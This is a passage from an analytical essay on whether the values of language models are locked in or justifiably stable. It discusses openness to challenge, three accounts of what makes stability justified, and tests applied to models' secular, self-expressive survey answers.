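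Such an order shows that outsiders can influence a developer's values, but it doesn't open those values to public challenge. By Pettit's standard of contestation, a value that one official or chief executive can replace at will may be under arbitrary control even when the replacement is an improvement. If a model's answers about abortion changed with each change of government, it would score very well on a measure of whether powerful people can revise its values, but a patient or priest with a good argument might still have no way to affect the next release.

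To test this, the researcher lists past revisions of a model's rules and answers and finds out who asked for each one, what reasons they gave and how the developer replied. Real members of the public, large customers and officials can then submit strong and weak objections to the same rule. If only powerful people get the rule changed, or the quality of an objection makes no difference, the value is closed to challenge in the sense that matters for lock-in.

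The record is easy to misread. A developer may already have planned the change that a critic takes credit for. A developer may also reject an objection for good reasons, so the researcher has to read the reply as well as count the revisions. A well-organised group can win changes with weak arguments, which looks like openness but gives everybody else less of a say. If a developer never publishes why it changed a model, outsiders may see the new answers without learning whose complaint, if any, led to them, as with Grok's answers about abortion.

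### What makes stability justified

People who accept all these test results might still disagree about whether a value's stability is justified, because they define "justified" differently.

On one view, a value is justified if it is true, or if the best reasons support it. Slavery is the clearest example. It is wrong whatever a vote or a complaints procedure decides, and a model that condemned it would be right even in a society that approved of it. The main objection is that somebody has to decide what the best reasons are, and people who are sure of their values tend to find that the best reasons support those values. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' judgments with some reference standard. They argue that on many questions reasonable people disagree and no single standard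 exists, so they would rather assess whether a judgment is reasonable and consistent. But consistency is a weak test, since De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues made a model more consistent without improving its judgment.

Others judge whether stability is justified by the procedure used to choose the values. People who disagree about rent control may still agree on a fair way to decide how a public chatbot should discuss it, such as a representative assembly that hears both sides. Those who lose have a reason to accept the outcome because they had an equal say. This approach suits contested questions well, but fair procedures can produce terrible decisions, and somebody has to choose who takes part. No single national assembly represents everyone affected by a model used in 100 countries. The participants' opinions may also come partly from earlier models, as in Qiu and colleagues' feedback loop.

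A third approach is to check only whether a value stays open to challenge. John Stuart Mill made the classic case for this in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that we are entitled to confidence in an opinion only if everyone is free to try to refute it and nobody has succeeded. This allows for the possibility that we are wrong about things we feel certain of, as people once were about slavery. The objection is that openness can do harm and can't apply to everything. A society is worse off if it reopens the question of whether slavery is wrong at every model release, and people with time and money can use a permanent right of challenge to wear others down. At least one commitment, the commitment to openness itself, also has to be closed to revision so that people who oppose openness can't end it.

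The three views give different answers in practice.

| Case | Best reasons | Fair procedure | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model condemns slavery, and its developer ignores all objections | Justified | Not justified | Not justified |
| A fair assembly settles how a model discusses rent control and bars any review for 20 years | Depends on the decision | Justified | Not justified |
| A developer chose a value alone but revises it whenever someone makes a good case | Depends on the value | Not justified | Justified |

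Justified stability requires both good reasons and openness, so only the last of these three cases can qualify, and only if the value is a good one. Someone who cares most about fair procedure would add a condition about who decides.

The choice also affects which tests deserve the most weight. If reasons matter most, the most important tests are how models respond to arguments and evidence and whether independent models agree. If fair procedure matters most, the main question is who can obtain a revision. If openness matters most, the tests need to show both that the model line can change and that outsiders can change it. One question in AIhub's summary is which of a model's beliefs should change over time and which should stay fixed. Measurement can't answer that without relying on one of these views.

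### The secular, self-expressive lean

In The Economist's survey, nearly every model gave answers that were secular and put self-expression ahead of security. This pattern is a natural candidate for lock-in because it appears in models from different companies and countries, but the five tests don't settle whether it is lock-in or justified stability.

| Test | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
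| Good and bad arguments | Models separate persuasive from unpersuasive replies poorly on other topics | Any trial with arguments about these survey questions |
| Changes in evidence, law or opinion | DeepSeek's R1 and V4 Flash are far apart on the secular axis | A link between any such shift and an event that should have caused it |
| Training and instructions | Political personalities move answers about progress and tradition a long way | Retraining on these questions, with a record of the side effects |
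| Independent models | Talkie, trained on text from before 1931, doesn't share the self-expressive lean | More models with clearly separate data and raters |
| Revision by outsiders | A government can set conditions for the models it buys | A record of objections to this lean and what became of them |

There are no data on this lean that would support a conclusion from the tests of arguments, changing evidence or outside revision. Writing the arguments for the first test would take some care. One of the survey's questions is how important God is in the respondent's life, and it is hard to say what would count as a good argument for a chatbot to change its answer. Questions about whether divorce or abortion can be justified would suit the test better.

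The secular part of the lean differs in strength between DeepSeek's two model generations. But a developer can change a model's answers by accident, and nobody has shown that new evidence or a shift in public opinion caused this difference.

Bućan and colleagues moved models a long way towards tradition with instructions that described a political personality in detail. When Haslett and colleagues just told models that they were Chinese nationals, the models' answers moved only slightly closer to those of Chinese people. This may be because models know what a hardline traditionalist would say but don't connect nationality with moral views, or because they have learned to avoid national stereotypes. Either way, users who state only their country will mostly get the usual lean. The experiments on small models in *Value Drifts* suggest that a developer could change the lean through training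 without much trouble, though none of them used these survey questions.

Talkie is the most informative model for judging whether the models reached their answers independently, because its training text clearly differs from the rest. Its different answers suggest that the other 24 models agree because they learned from recent and largely overlapping text. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence for the lean than 24 separate opinions would be. This doesn't show that the lean is mistaken, since modern writers may have abandoned the attitudes of 1930 for good reasons.
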